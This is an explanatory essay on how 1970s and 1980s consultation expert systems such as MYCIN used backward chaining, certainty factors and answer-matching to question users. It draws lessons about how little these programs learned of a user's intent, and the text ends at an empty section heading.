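# What interactive expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reveal about eliciting intent from users

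## What a consultation program was and what it needed from its user

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying the knowledge of human experts, which its builders store separately from the program code. Artificial intelligence researchers built the best-known examples in the 1970s and early 1980s, for jobs such as choosing antibiotics and assessing mineral deposits. Many were consultation programs, which questioned a user about the facts of a case and then gave advice. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised physicians on treating infections, made the approach widely known. *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, by two of MYCIN's builders (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), collects about ten years of work on MYCIN and the programs that grew out of it.

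In the *Foreword* to that book, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1984) noted that people sometimes call the term "expert system" a pun, because it covers both a program that is expert at some real human skill and a program that acts as a consultant, advising someone who has a task. Human consultants usually begin by finding out what the client wants, whereas MYCIN's first question about a case was the patient's name.

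### The parts of an expert system

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the book's opening chapter, divides an expert system like MYCIN into two main parts. One of them, the knowledge base, held the program's knowledge of its subject, mostly as rules. A rule is an if-then statement that links conditions to a conclusion, often with a stated strength. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle gives a typical one: if an organism is negative on the Gram stain (a dye test for bacteria), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1) that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. MYCIN grew to about 500 such rules.

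The other part was the inference engine, the general procedure that selects rules and applies them to the case. It contained no medical knowledge. The Stanford group later removed MYCIN's medical rules and used the rest, which they named EMYCIN, as a framework for expert systems on other subjects. In addition to these two parts, the program had user dialogue routines that printed questions, read the replies and displayed advice.

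Such a program involved three groups of people. Experts supplied the knowledge, and engineers helped them put it into rules. Routine users, who played no part in writing the rules, came later for advice.

An inference engine can run the same rules in two directions. Suppose a program for householders contains just two:

1. If the kitchen light is dead and the fridge is dead, then the flat has no power.
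2. If the flat has no power and the neighbours do, then the flat's main breaker has tripped.

Forward chaining starts from the facts supplied and draws whatever conclusions they allow. The householder reports a dead light, a dead fridge and lit windows next door. The engine applies rule 1 and records that the flat has no power. Rule 2 then applies, and the engine concludes that the breaker has tripped.

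Backward chaining starts from a conclusion to be settled and works back to the facts needed, asking the user for any it cannot infer. Here the engine starts with whether the breaker has tripped. Rule 2 bears on that, but its first condition is whether the flat has power, which nobody has told the program. The engine therefore turns to rule 1, which can settle it. No rule concludes anything about the light or the fridge, so the program asks the householder about each, and then about the neighbours. The logic is the same as before, but the householder only has to answer questions, whereas a forward-chaining program needs a description of the situation before it can start.

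MYCIN worked mainly backward, for reasons that had as much to do with language as with medicine. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, letting physicians begin by describing the patient would have required a program that could understand their English, a problem the group thought extremely difficult and wanted to avoid. Because the program controlled the dialogue, it could ask questions that physicians could answer in one or two words. But physicians could not volunteer a fact they knew to be crucial and had to wait until the program asked for it.

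### A session with MYCIN

The book's appendix, *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, reproduces a full session on a real Stanford patient, although MYCIN played no part in that patient's treatment. The optional instructions describe the program as an adviser on therapy for infectious disease and include the sentence "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection." The first numbered questions, which come next, cover the patient's name, age, sex and race. The user types "MAEL" for the sex, and the program corrects it to "MALE".

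The program then presents tables for laboratory cultures and drugs. The user reports one culture, taken from the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, with the result still pending. Question 14 is whether the patient has recently had persistent headache or other abnormal neurological symptoms, and question 15 is whether a physician has observed signs such as a rigid neck or seizures. The user answers yes to both, and the program prints that it will associate the culture with meningitis. About twenty more prompts follow, most answerable with yes or no. They cover the chest X-ray, rashes, contact with contagious disease, past surgery, crowded living conditions and drinking.

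At question 35, whether the patient acquired the meningitis in hospital, the user types WHY instead of answering. The program displays the rule behind the question, listing the five conditions already established and the one still open, and then repeats the question. The user types HOW twice, to ask how the program established that the infection is bacterial and that the patient is more than 10 days old. The program lists seven rules by number for the first condition, with the strength of the evidence from each, and cites the age of 34 that the user gave at question 2 for the second. The user then answers yes. After question 39, the program lists four kinds of bacteria that treatment should cover. It prompts for allergies, kidney function and weight, and after 43 numbered prompts it recommends ampicillin together with gentamicin, with doses for a 70-kilogram patient.

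MYCIN needed a physician to supply much of its input as well as to receive its advice. Anyone can read a weight off a chart, but it takes clinical judgement to decide whether a history is consistent with epiglottitis (a swelling at the top of the windpipe) or whether a patient counts as a "compromised host".

The program asked about the physician's preferences only after it had displayed its recommendation. It offered the next-best therapy and asked which of the recommended drugs, if any, to leave out. The user typed AMPICILLIN. Without asking for a reason, the program produced a second regimen, gentamicin with penicillin, and rated it equivalent to the first.

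### The main programs

MYCIN's long interview was one arrangement among several. The five programs that matter most here started within a decade of each other.

- **1971: INTERNIST-I.** At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople set out to help physicians diagnose difficult cases across the whole of internal medicine, a project whose course Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, has traced. Instead of if-then rules the program had weighted profiles of more than 500 diseases. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, judged it not yet reliable enough for clinical use. Here the user opened the exchange. In the session that Pople (1982), in *Internist-I transcript*, annotated,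 the user enters 25 findings in a fixed vocabulary before the program asks about any particular symptom.
- **1972: MYCIN.** The project began that spring with discussions between medical and computer science researchers, according to the *Preface* to the Stanford book, and Edward Shortliffe described the first version in a doctoral dissertation in 1974. The intended users were physicians choosing antibiotics, though the program never entered routine patient care.
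- **Mid-1970s: PROSPECTOR.** The research institute SRI built this program to judge how well a site matched known types of ore deposit, which it represented as networks of inference rules, as Hart, Duda and Einaudi (1978), in *PROSPECTOR*, explained. Its main intended user was an exploration geologist in the early stages of investigating a possible drilling site.
- **1978: R1, later XCON.** John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University developed R1 for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers could pick their own components. McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), reported that the company had used it regularly since January 1980. It read a customer's purchase order, made the order complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. It chained forward from the order and interviewed nobody, so it was an expert system but not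 a consultation program.
- **1979: ONCOCIN.** MYCIN's successor at Stanford advised cancer physicians who were treating patients under experimental plans, each of which could run to 40 or 60 pages. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, described a design that mixed forward and backward chaining. Physicians filled in an on-screen version of their usual form, largely in whatever order they liked. The program went into limited clinic use in May 1981.

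### Case facts and intent

All five programs needed case facts, which are information about the situation on which someone seeks advice, such as a laboratory result, a rock type or a list of components. A PROSPECTOR trial for the US Department of Energy showed how much the program's results depended on these facts. In *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation*, Gaschnig (1980) had several geologists independently fill in questionnaires about the same regions. The scores were fairly close for most regions, but for Northwest Gillette they ranged from 0.10 to more than 3.6 on a scale from −5 to 5, because the geologists had reported different facts about it.

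Intent is what the user is trying to achieve, along with the limits and preferences that affect it. Two physicians could give identical answers to all 43 of MYCIN's prompts and still want different things, and nothing in the main interview would have revealed the difference. One might want a regimen to start within the hour, and the other a check on a colleague's prescription.

The Stanford group settled MYCIN's purpose before any physician used the program, based on studies of how hospitals used antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a survey of a 500-bed community hospital in which an expert panel judged only 13% of antibiotic treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational. Among the patients who needed an antibiotic but received irrational treatment, 62.5% had been given a drug unsuited to their condition. The group therefore made choosing the drug MYCIN's task. The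 survey is good evidence of a need across a hospital but no evidence of what a particular physician at a terminal wants, and the group did not design the interview to find that out.

The group adopted the interview format partly for convenience. Their first idea was a program that would monitor prescriptions and issue warnings, drawing its data from the pharmacy, laboratory and bacteriology computers at Stanford. That program would have needed expert knowledge of antibiotics too, and having a physician type in the data spared the group the trouble of linking three machines. Many of MYCIN's questions were therefore a substitute for a data connection, not an early attempt to draw out what a client had in mind.

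The designers wrote the finished program's purpose as a rule. When the user in the sample session types WHY twice in a row at question 39, the second reply displays rule 92, which directs the program to determine the best therapy from the drugs likely to work against the significant organisms. Every question in the interview served that goal. The designers had also fixed the trade-offs, seeking effective cover against the likely organisms with as few drugs and as little toxicity as possible. A physician who weighed these differently could reject a drug afterwards but could not tell the program why.

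Users had some choice about the purpose of a consultation. A MYCIN user who already had a diagnosis could type REC at the start to get a shorter session on therapy alone. The same command, typed in the question period after a session, compared the user's own prescription with the program's. ONCOCIN's users selected a task before the program did anything. But the designers had listed the purposes in advance, and users had to know the list and pick from it.

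R1's fixed purpose could leave out what a particular customer wanted. Customers' orders were often incomplete, and R1 added any missing components without going back to the customer. The resulting computer worked, but a technically correct configuration could still differ from the one the customer had in mind. *Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints* explains that R1 at first had no way to accept requirements specific to one customer, and that its developers had to add rules to handle them.

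Unlike consultation programs, today's assistants and agents accept almost any request, so no designer has settled beforehand what the next user wants. An assistant is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, that answers people in conversation; an agent also takes actions through software tools. In late 2026 the same assistant can explain a blood test, draft a lease or find the error in a spreadsheet, and agents carry out long jobs such as writing and testing software.

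Suppose someone tells an assistant that their father has a fever and a stiff neck. These are case facts, much like the answers to questions 14 and 15 in the Stanford session. The person may want to know whether to call an ambulance, or may be home from the hospital and want help telling a sister. The assistant would need to know whether the father is confused or has a rash in the first case, and what the sister already knows in the second. MYCIN could work backward to the facts it needed because its designers had supplied the goal. An assistant can't do this until it has inferred or asked what the person is trying to do.

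## How MYCIN's rules decided which question to ask

MYCIN's builders wrote a single rule that stood for the whole task. A consultation was the program's attempt to apply that rule to a patient, with no script of questions. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains how this attempt could produce a long interview that differed from patient to patient. The chapter describes the program as it stood in 1975, with about 200 rules.

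The rule is RULE092, which the user in the sample session brought up by typing WHY twice. Shortliffe called it the goal rule. Its two conditions are that some organism requires therapy and that the program has considered whether other organisms might, even though no current culture has produced them. If both hold, the program chooses the therapy. If they turn out false, it reports that the patient needs no treatment. When a session opens, the program has no information about either condition, and it prints almost every question to get some.

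### MONITOR and FINDOUT

MYCIN stored the facts of a case as values of what its builders called clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture, the shape of an organism or the weight of a patient. It had 65 parameters in 1975. For each one, it kept a list of the rules for drawing conclusions about it and, in most cases, the wording of a question to ask the user.

Two procedures used this material. MONITOR decided whether a rule applied, by working through the rule's conditions in order:

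1. If a condition depended on a parameter that had no value yet, MONITOR called FINDOUT to get one.
2. If the condition was true, MONITOR went on to the next.
3. If the condition was false, or if its truth remained unknown, MONITOR dropped the rule.
4. Once every condition had passed, MONITOR added the rule's conclusion to the record of the case.

FINDOUT could get a parameter's value by asking the user or by applying rules, and the kind of parameter determined which it tried first. Physicians can often read an organism's identity from a laboratory report. MYCIN's builders marked parameters like this as LABDATA, and FINDOUT asked for them immediately, using the rules only if the user answered UNKNOWN. Even a clinician has to infer other values, such as whether an organism is a contaminant or whether an earlier drug worked. For these, FINDOUT tried the rules first and asked the user only if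 they could not determine the value.

To try the rules, FINDOUT passed each rule on the parameter's list to MONITOR. If a rule's conditions depended on other missing values, MONITOR called FINDOUT again. The two procedures called each other, a level deeper each time, until FINDOUT reached a value that was already in the record or that the user could supply. This recursion produced the whole dialogue without anyone having to specify how one rule connected with another. When an expert contributed a new rule, the program added it to the list for the parameter in the rule's conclusion, and the rule could then lead to new questions.

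The split between asking and inferring was a compromise. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, noted that a program that always tried its rules first would ask the fewest questions, but it might search for a long time and reach a doubtful answer to a question the user could have answered with certainty. They knew of no method that guaranteed the best balance, but reported that the LABDATA distinction had worked well in practice.

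### From the goal rule to the culture site

The opening of a consultation shows how many steps could lie behind one simple question. Shortliffe traced the chain as follows.

1. MONITOR starts on RULE092. Its first condition depends on a parameter named TREATFOR, which concerns the organisms that require therapy. TREATFOR has no value, so MONITOR calls FINDOUT.
2. TREATFOR is not LABDATA. FINDOUT therefore fetches the list of rules that can settle it, which contains RULE090 and RULE149, and passes RULE090 to MONITOR.
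3. According to RULE090, an organism associated with significant disease requires therapy. The record does not contain any organisms yet, so the program first asks the user about cultures and what grew in them.
4. For each organism that the user reports, MONITOR now needs to establish whether it is significant. This too is a matter for inference, and FINDOUT fetches five rules, beginning with RULE038.
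5. RULE038 makes an organism probably significant if it came from a site that is normally sterile. To test this, MONITOR needs the site of the culture.
6. No rule can infer the site of a culture, so FINDOUT has to ask.

In a session that Davis and colleagues printed, the program asks "From what site was the specimen for CULTURE-1 taken?" and the user types BLOOD. Blood is normally sterile, so RULE038 succeeds and the program records evidence that the organism is significant. FINDOUT then works through the other four rules on the list before MONITOR returns to RULE090. The physician sees none of this, so a question about a specimen looks like an item on a form, although the program uses the answer to decide whether the patient needs treatment.

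The procedure ran again near the end of the session. Once both conditions of the goal rule held, the program chose a provisional drug for each likely organism and set a new goal for each drug, to find any reason not to give it. One rule excluded tetracycline for young children, whose bones and teeth are still developing. Such rules depended on facts that had not been used to identify the infection, so the program in the sample session asked about allergies and kidney function after it had listed the likely bacteria.

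### Questions the program could skip

MYCIN did not always ask three questions to test a rule with three conditions. RULE042, another of the five rules about significance, tested the site of the culture first. If the site was wrong, MONITOR dropped the rule without looking for the other two values. With the conditions in the opposite order, the program might have asked for both values before finding that the rule did not apply. The builders therefore put the parameters that appeared in the most rules first, so that one answer could eliminate many rules.

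If an earlier answer had already made the fourth condition of a rule false, MONITOR would still begin with the first and could ask three pointless questions before reaching the fourth. The group later added a preview step, in which the program compared the whole rule with the record before asking for anything. The group also let a few rules run forward. If the user named an organism with certainty, the program immediately filled in its shape and Gram stain reaction without asking about either.

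The program also avoided asking for the same value twice. When MONITOR had to check whether an organism was *E. coli*, FINDOUT gathered all the evidence it could for every possible identity, then marked the parameter as traced. Any later condition about that organism's identity used the stored result, even if the result was "unknown". A second organism had its own values, so the program could ask the same question again about that one.

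Exhaustive tracing sometimes gathered information that no rule needed. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the Stanford book, the group accepted this because physicians preferred to finish one topic before starting another. A program that asked about *E. coli*, moved to other matters and then returned to *Klebsiella* would have irritated them. In one large exception to exhaustive tracing, FINDOUT first looked for a chain of rules that could settle the matter with complete certainty from what was already in the record. It did this before consulting the full list of rules or even asking for a laboratory value, and if it found such a chain, it ignored the other rules.

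Some rules delayed a question until the program had a reason to ask it. One of the group's medical experts said that he would ask about the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas* infection only if he already suspected that organism. RULE040, which concludes that the organism is *Pseudomonas*, therefore checks whether *Pseudomonas* is already a possibility before it checks for the lesions. FINDOUT tried rules of this kind only after all the others. Without such a rule, the program would have asked about these rare lesions in cases where no physician would have thought of them.

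Rules could also form a circle, with A helping to establish B, B helping to establish C, and C helping to establish A. To prevent an endless search, MONITOR ignored any rule that depended on a parameter FINDOUT was already tracing.

### The arithmetic of certainty

Few of MYCIN's medical rules were certain. To calculate with partial evidence, the program attached a certainty factor to every value it stored and every conclusion its rules drew. This number, from −1 to +1, measures how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a statement. +1 means the statement is definitely true, −1 means it is definitely false, and 0 means there is either no evidence or the evidence is evenly balanced.

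Shortliffe worked through an example. A rule concludes, with a strength of 0.8, that an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. It has three conditions, and the record supports them to different degrees:

| Condition | Certainty in the record |
|---|---|
| The organism is negative on the Gram stain | 1.0 |
| The organism is rod-shaped | 0.8 |
| The organism grows in air | 0.6 |

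The program takes the lowest of the three numbers as the certainty of all the conditions together, which gives 0.6. Davis and colleagues defended this as a conservative choice, since the conclusion depends on every condition being true. The program then multiplies by the strength of the rule:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Now suppose that a second rule, working from different evidence, supports the same conclusion at 0.5. If X is the certainty so far and Y is the contribution of the new rule, the combined certainty is

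X + Y(1 − X) = 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

A rule that contributes 0.5 closes half the remaining distance to certainty. The order in which the program tried the two rules did not affect the total.

If the user answers UNKNOWN when asked whether the organism grows in air, and no other rule can supply the answer, MONITOR drops the first rule altogether, despite the solid evidence on its other two conditions. Only the second rule then supports the conclusion, which stands at 0.5. The missing answer is not evidence against the conclusion, but it removes the 0.24 that the first rule would have added. A user who was fairly sure could keep the first rule in use by giving an answer with a certainty number attached.

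Certainty factors also influenced which questions the program asked. MONITOR treated a condition as true only if its certainty was above 0.2. If the certainty of a rod shape had been 0.2 or less, MONITOR would have dropped the rule and not asked about growth in air for that rule. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the group's retrospective chapter on the scheme, explains that the threshold had no basis in the theory of certainty factors. The builders added it because a rule resting on such weak evidence could contribute too little to justify questioning a physician.

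The threshold caused trouble when evidence conflicted. At first, the program combined the evidence for a conclusion and the evidence against it separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total for a conclusion to 0.999. A single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just under the threshold, and the program would treat a well-supported conclusion as unestablished. In about 1977 the group changed the formula for conflicting evidence, dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. The same case now gave 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or more than 0.99. The formula for rules that agreed did not change.

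Another weakness was that totals rose quickly when many weak rules agreed, whether or not their evidence was independent. Ten rules contributing 0.3 each bring a conclusion to 0.97. Totals also depended on how an expert divided knowledge into rules. Suppose any one of three findings supports a conclusion at 0.5, and all three are definitely present. A single rule that accepts any of them gives 0.5, while three separate rules give 0.875. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later examined the scheme's limits and recommended belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

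The group kept certainty factors in MYCIN because the program's decisions were good in spite of these faults. MYCIN only had to identify a set of likely organisms for the drugs to cover, not the single most likely one, so errors in ranking within the set often made no difference to the treatment. This defence would not apply to a program that had to name one answer.

Most certainty factors combined how likely something was with how much it would matter. The rule suggesting *Pseudomonas* in a patient with burns omitted several other organisms that can infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, and the experts wanted to be sure that the program considered it. The certainty factor therefore included the experts' judgement about how much risk to accept, and a physician who wanted to accept more or less risk could neither see that judgement separately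 nor change it.

### Why the questions came in the order they did

In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the Stanford group wrote that the wish to avoid processing natural language "accounts in large part" for the choice of backward chaining. They had made the choice to spare physicians the annoyance of a program that misunderstood them, but they admitted that it served users poorly.

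*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* gives further reasons. The group did not want to make physicians learn a special input language, the obvious alternative to English. MYCIN also lacked the starting data available to DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. DENDRAL could run its rules forward because it began with a mass spectrum, a set of measurements that narrowed the possibilities from the start, whereas MYCIN had to gather its evidence piece by piece. This technical argument is sound, but the language problem is no less important, because a physician's opening description of the patient could have narrowed the possibilities much as the spectrum did, if the program had been able to understand it.

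Once the program was in control, it asked questions in the order in which its rules required the answers. Davis and colleagues had stated a goal that the sequence should reflect the sense of purpose of the medical field, not the convenience of programmers. But the rules on each parameter's list were in an arbitrary order, usually the order in which the experts had contributed them. Although this order had no effect on the advice, because the program tried all the relevant rules and the arithmetic gave the same total either way, it had a large effect on the conversation. In the sample session, the program did not ask about headache or a stiff neck until questions 14 and 15, although a physician describing a possible case of meningitis to a colleague would probably have begun with them.

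Physicians complained when the basic questions about a culture did not come first, because they were used to discussing its site, timing and method as soon as someone mentioned it. In response, the builders gave each type of object a short list of parameters, called MAINPROPS, which the program traced as soon as it created an object of that type. In the session that Davis and colleagues printed, the program announces CULTURE-1 and asks for its site without waiting for RULE038 to need it, then asks for the date and time. After that it introduces ORGANISM-1 and asks for the organism's identity.

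The change made the interview more natural, but the program no longer always followed the principle of asking a question only when a rule needed the answer. The group thought the extra questions were a risk worth taking. It also wrote meta-rules, which are rules about the use of other rules. One of them made the program ask about cultures that had grown bacteria before it asked about those that had not. The group acknowledged that the order of questions still often seemed unfocused. It also tried to let physicians start with a description of the patient, but never got that to work well enough to include in MYCIN.

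### The same procedure in other fields

*Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how William van Melle tested, in the autumn of 1974, whether MONITOR and FINDOUT would work on a subject other than medicine. He chose the horn circuit of a 1975 Pontiac because it was simple, and turned the service manual's instructions for it into fifteen rules. One rule was to replace the relay if the horn was dead, the relay clicked when someone pressed the button, and a test lamp connected to a particular terminal stayed dark. Because the rules were all certain, the program did not need MYCIN's arithmetic for weighing partial evidence. The rest of MYCIN's machinery produced a working consultation.

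The trial turned up a few places where the general code contained medical terms. For example, it sometimes used the word "organism" for any cause of a problem. The trial led the Stanford group to start work on EMYCIN (short for Essential MYCIN). Van Melle (1979) reported in *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* that people had used EMYCIN to build consultation systems in several areas of medicine and one branch of engineering. The group also rebuilt MYCIN itself using EMYCIN.

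EMYCIN mainly benefited the people who wrote such programs, helping them enter rules, keep track of parameters and find mistakes. Each new system still interviewed its users much as MYCIN had. Someone also still had to decide the purpose of the consultation in advance, because FINDOUT had nothing to trace without a top goal.

Because its goal was fixed, the program never had to guess why someone was using it, and it could justify every question except the standard opening ones by its connection to that goal. But the user's replies only determined which branches of the search the program followed and could not change the goal itself. A driver who only wanted to know whether it was safe to drive home without a horn would have faced the same questions about the relay as a mechanic ready to replace it.

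MYCIN's design left out the user's purpose. In 1975 the program could store facts about ten kinds of object: the patient, current and past cultures, the organisms from each, three categories of drug the patient had received, operations, and the therapies under consideration. The physician was not among them, so even if a rule had needed to know what the physician hoped to achieve, the program would have had no object to attach the answer to.

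A sample session from the EMYCIN manual shows the same arrangement on a small scale. Someone is building a program to advise companies on business problems. Before writing any rules, the builder tells EMYCIN that the goal is to determine which tools to use, and that the program should always ask for the company's name, the type of problem (payroll or inventory) and the number of employees. The builder then writes a single rule, which recommends a large computer if the problem is payroll and the company has more than 1,000 employees.

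In the first test, the user enters IBM, payroll and ten million employees, and the program recommends a large computer. In a later test, the user enters Stanford and inventory. The only rule has already failed, so backward chaining would have led to no more questions. The program still asks how many people Stanford employs, because that question is on the list for every company. The user types 10,000, and the program reports that it cannot reach any conclusion about the tools to use. More rules about inventory would have fixed that failure, but they would not have helped a user whose problem was with something other than payroll or inventory, or one who was not looking for a tool.

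## How answers were recorded and why users could not always give them

MYCIN's rules tested for particular values. A rule that tested for ROD could not use the answer "like a little stick", so the program had to turn every typed answer into a term from its own vocabulary. The builders put a good deal of work into this step because they expected physicians to abandon a program that kept rejecting what they typed.

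### From a typed reply to a stored value

Each clinical parameter came with a description of the answers it could take, as Shortliffe explained. Some parameters accepted only yes or no, some a number, and some one item from a list, such as the names of all the bacteria known to the program. When the user replied to an ordinary question, MYCIN tried to match the reply in stages:

1. It compared the reply with the expected answers and carried on if it found a match.
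2. If there was no match, it looked in a dictionary of synonyms.
3. If that failed, it ran a spelling corrector. When a small typing error would explain the reply, the program printed its correction and continued, as it did with "MAEL" in the sample session.
4. If nothing worked, it told the user that it did not recognise the answer, displayed some sample answers and asked again.

Users could also get help before answering. Typing a question mark showed sample answers and sometimes a fuller definition of the question, and typing two showed every answer the program would recognise. Users could type just the first few letters of an answer if they matched only one possibility. The program also converted units. When it asked for how many days the patient in the sample session had shown abnormal neurological signs, it accepted the user's answer of "7.2 HOURS".

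A user who was unsure could add a number in brackets after an answer. In Shortliffe's example, the user replies ENTEROCOCCUS (8) to a question about the identity of an organism. The program divided the 8 by 10 to get a certainty factor, replaced the name with the equivalent term in its rules, and stored STREPTOCOCCUS-GROUP-D at 0.8. The builders asked for whole numbers partly to discourage users from thinking of them as probabilities. A user could also divide an answer among several values. For example, a user asked whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs might give clumps a 6, chains a 3 and pairs a −8. Shortliffe noted that without this option the same user might have typed UNKNOWN, which would have given the program much less information.

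The program treated an answer without a number as completely certain. If the parameter could have only one true value, this also ruled out all the others. A physician who was fairly confident of an organism's identity but typed only its name therefore told the program to reject every alternative. The instructions explained the convention and warned that users would probably be unable to answer some questions with certainty, but the user in the sample session did not attach a number to any answer.

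MYCIN handled diagnoses differently, because a patient can have several at once and physicians can describe each in many ways. If it had asked "What is the infectious disease diagnosis for PATIENT-1?", a physician might have replied "A meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin", and the program would have had to recognize that this meant meningitis. To avoid this problem, the builders had MYCIN ask only about the diagnosis mentioned in the current rule, as in "Is there evidence that the patient has a meningitis?" The program could easily process a yes or no answer, but physicians could confirm or deny only the diagnoses it brought up.

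To correct an earlier answer in MYCIN, the user typed CHANGE and the number of the question. The program might already have drawn conclusions from the old answer, and it was hard to remove one answer's contribution from a certainty factor that several rules had built up, so the builders made the program start again. MYCIN kept a separate table of everything the user had typed. It deleted the faulty answer from this table, erased all the conclusions it had drawn and reran the consultation, taking the remaining answers from the table. When it reached the question that needed a new answer, it asked the user, and the consultation could take a different course from there. The rerun sometimes took a while, so the instructions advised users to avoid going back if they could.

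### When the same word meant different things

All these checks dealt with the form of an answer, but a question could cause trouble even if the reply was correctly formed. In *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, Finin, Joshi and Webber (1986) gave the example of a medical program that asks "Is renal function stable?" and a user who wants to know what "stable" means.

Suppose the patient's kidneys failed years ago and have worked equally badly ever since. One physician might answer yes, because nothing has changed. Another might take "stable" to mean that the kidneys are working adequately, and answer no. A program with MYCIN's checks would accept either answer and store it as certain. The user in the example noticed the ambiguity and asked about it, but a user with only one meaning in mind would have had no reason to ask. Gaines's *Designing Expert Systems for Usability*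 describes this as a general problem of expert systems, which ask questions in specialist terms with "no assurance that these terms are understood as intended".

MYCIN's builders reduced the risk by writing definitions into some questions. In the opening instructions of the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the program asks whether a patient has a risk factor for tuberculosis and lists five such factors only after the user types a question mark. In the consultation that follows, the question includes the list.

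Giving examples was less effective. Question 21 in the same session asks whether the patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection) and offers alcoholism, sickle-cell disease and immunosuppression as examples. The user answers yes, but then answers no to immunosuppression at question 22 and no to a recent history of alcoholism at question 34. At question 39 the user confirms that the patient has burns, which were not among the examples. The user may have been thinking of the burns, sickle-cell disease or something else when answering question 21. MYCIN stored the yes without asking for the reason, and any rule that tested for a compromised host would have treated all these cases alike.

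One remedy would be for the program to adopt the user's terms. Finin and colleagues cited E. J. Cassell's book on how doctors talk with patients. Cassell argues that a physician taking a history should use the patient's words for symptoms and check what the patient means by them. In one of his interviews, a patient reports diarrhoea. When the physician asks what that means, the patient withdraws the word and describes feeling gassy and passing something that might have been mucus. A program that recorded diarrhoea at the first mention would have stored incorrect information, even though the patient answered honestly.

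A physician can use a hesitant reply like that one. Finin and colleagues thought it would be foolish to have a program ask "What do you mean by 'often'?" and expect an answer the program could process. Otherwise, users had to adopt the program's terms, and the program had to be able to explain them. TEXT, one of the systems they described, composed definitions from the contents of a database. It defined an aircraft carrier by ranges of displacement and length, and added that a ship belonged to this class if its hull number began with CV. This definition accurately described how the database classified ships, but it left out what a carrier is for. Finin and colleagues concluded that it was unclear who should adapt to whom.

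*Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the Stanford group's book, acknowledges that observers make mistakes, from checking the wrong box to choosing their words poorly. To protect the program from wrong answers, the group relied mainly on several overlapping kinds of evidence. For example, a high fever and a high white-cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so an error in one should have little effect on the conclusion. The group admitted that using overlapping evidence conflicted with the certainty arithmetic, which assumed that pieces of evidence were independent.

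Redundancy works well against isolated slips but less well against a misunderstood term, because the same misunderstanding can affect every answer that involves the term. It also cannot help when a single fact decides the matter, as a penicillin allergy may.

### The reasons behind "I don't know"

Physicians could use MYCIN's UNKNOWN command when they had no answer, usually because the data were unavailable. Finin and colleagues pointed out that people say "I don't know" for many reasons, and that a helpful program should respond differently to each.

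| Why the user does not answer | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| The question contains an unfamiliar term | Define the term or ask the question without it |
| The user is unsure that the program means the same thing by the question | Restate the question in other words |
| The user does not know how to find the answer | Suggest a way to find it |
| The user has forgotten | Ask about things that would provide strong clues |
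| The information is not to hand, such as a laboratory result | Continue as far as possible and finish when it arrives |
| The user will not answer without knowing the reason for the question | Give the reason |
| The user thinks the question is irrelevant, or does not want to reveal the answer | Try another line of reasoning, or explain why the program cannot continue |

Several of their examples replace a hard question with an easier one. If a user cannot tell whether a file is in ASCII, a standard code for plain text, the program asks whether the file is readable when printed on the user's terminal. If a user cannot remember having a tetanus injection in the last two years, the program asks whether an animal has bitten them in that time, whether the bite was treated, and whether the treatment included an injection. If all three answers are yes, the program concludes that the injection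 was probably for tetanus. It infers this from how doctors usually treat bites, since the user still does not remember a tetanus injection.

MYCIN could deal with some of these difficulties. The question mark helped with unfamiliar terms, and WHY gave the reason for a question. The program also handled missing data reasonably well. In a second session in the *Annotated Typescript*, the patient is a three-year-old girl with suspected meningitis. When prompted for her creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, the user types UNKNOWN, and then gives the same reply for a related blood measurement. MYCIN still recommends two drugs with doses, but adds that severe kidney failure would require a different dose of one of them, and that it needs one of the two measurements to make the adjustment. The builders also planned to let physicians save a case and return a day or so later with new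 results, without retyping the answers that still held.

MYCIN had no command for a user who had forgotten a fact or did not know how to establish it. Users also had to recognise what was stopping them from answering and remember the right command. Finin and colleagues suggested three ways for a program to find out why a user could not answer. It could offer a menu or, as MYCIN had, a set of keywords, predict from a model of the user which terms would be unfamiliar, or interpret a reply in ordinary English.

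Sometimes the user has not yet decided on an answer. In another of the paper's examples, a program that recommends restaurants asks how much the user wants to spend. The user's budget depends on the kind of food, which the program has not yet asked about, so the user needs to be able to defer the question. The user cannot look up or remember the budget, as they might a fact about the case, because it is a preference they have not yet formed.

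### Free text and the facts that users leave out

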